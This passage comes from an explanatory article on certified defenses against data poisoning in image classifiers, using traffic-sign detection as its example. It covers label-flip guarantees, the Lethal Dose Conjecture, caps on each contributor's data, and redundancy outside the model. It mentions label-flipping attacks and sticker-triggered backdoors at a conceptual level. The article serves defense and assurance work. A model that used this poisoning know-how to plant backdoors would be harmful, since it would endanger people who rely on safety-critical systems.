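The version for changed labels is much more practical. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 groups, it guaranteed that predictions for half of the test images would withstand 392 changed labels, and clean accuracy was 89.0%. The corresponding figure for an earlier method based on random label noise was 175 labels. The FLIP attack was still weak with 150 changed labels, so a guarantee of this size would make such an attack considerably harder. Like the earlier method, this version does not cover altered images.

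*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees by dividing the data more finely and using each sample in several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate predictions require at least *n* samples, a dataset of *N* samples can tolerate only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If a model needed 1,000 images to learn the signs, a set of 52,000 could tolerate on the order of 52 poisoned images. If the conjecture is true, partition methods that use the most data-efficient way of learning are already within a constant factor of the best possible result, so there may be little room for further improvement. A pretrained network needs fewer new examples, but it could already contain a backdoor.

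With a guarantee that covers 20 samples, the assurance argument only has to assume that nobody has added or removed more than 20 samples, rather than that nobody has altered the data at all. This weaker assumption still needs evidence. One option is to accept no more than 20 images from any one contributor, so that a single dishonest contributor could not exceed the limit. For 52,000 images, that would require at least 2,600 contributors. A crowdsourcing project might have that many, but it would also have to prevent one person from opening several accounts.

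### Safeguards outside the model

A vehicle can also be designed to stay safe when its sign detector is wrong. In the traffic-sign example, the camera captures each sign in many frames, and the decision software can wait for more evidence before acting. This protects well against random misses. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a miss, the detector would miss ten frames in a row about once in ten trillion signs. Real misses are less independent because fog, for example, affects every frame. A sticker that triggers a backdoor is also visible in every frame, so the detector could misread all ten.

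A source of information that does not use the camera would help more. Hawkins mentions that a vehicle could combine the camera's result with its satellite position to estimate how likely a stop sign is at that location. Under AMLAS, developers can count such redundancy when they decide how much assurance the model needs, as long as the redundant component does not rely on machine learning. A map that shows a stop sign could then override a "speed limit" reading. But the map is also data, so the developer has to ask who can change it.
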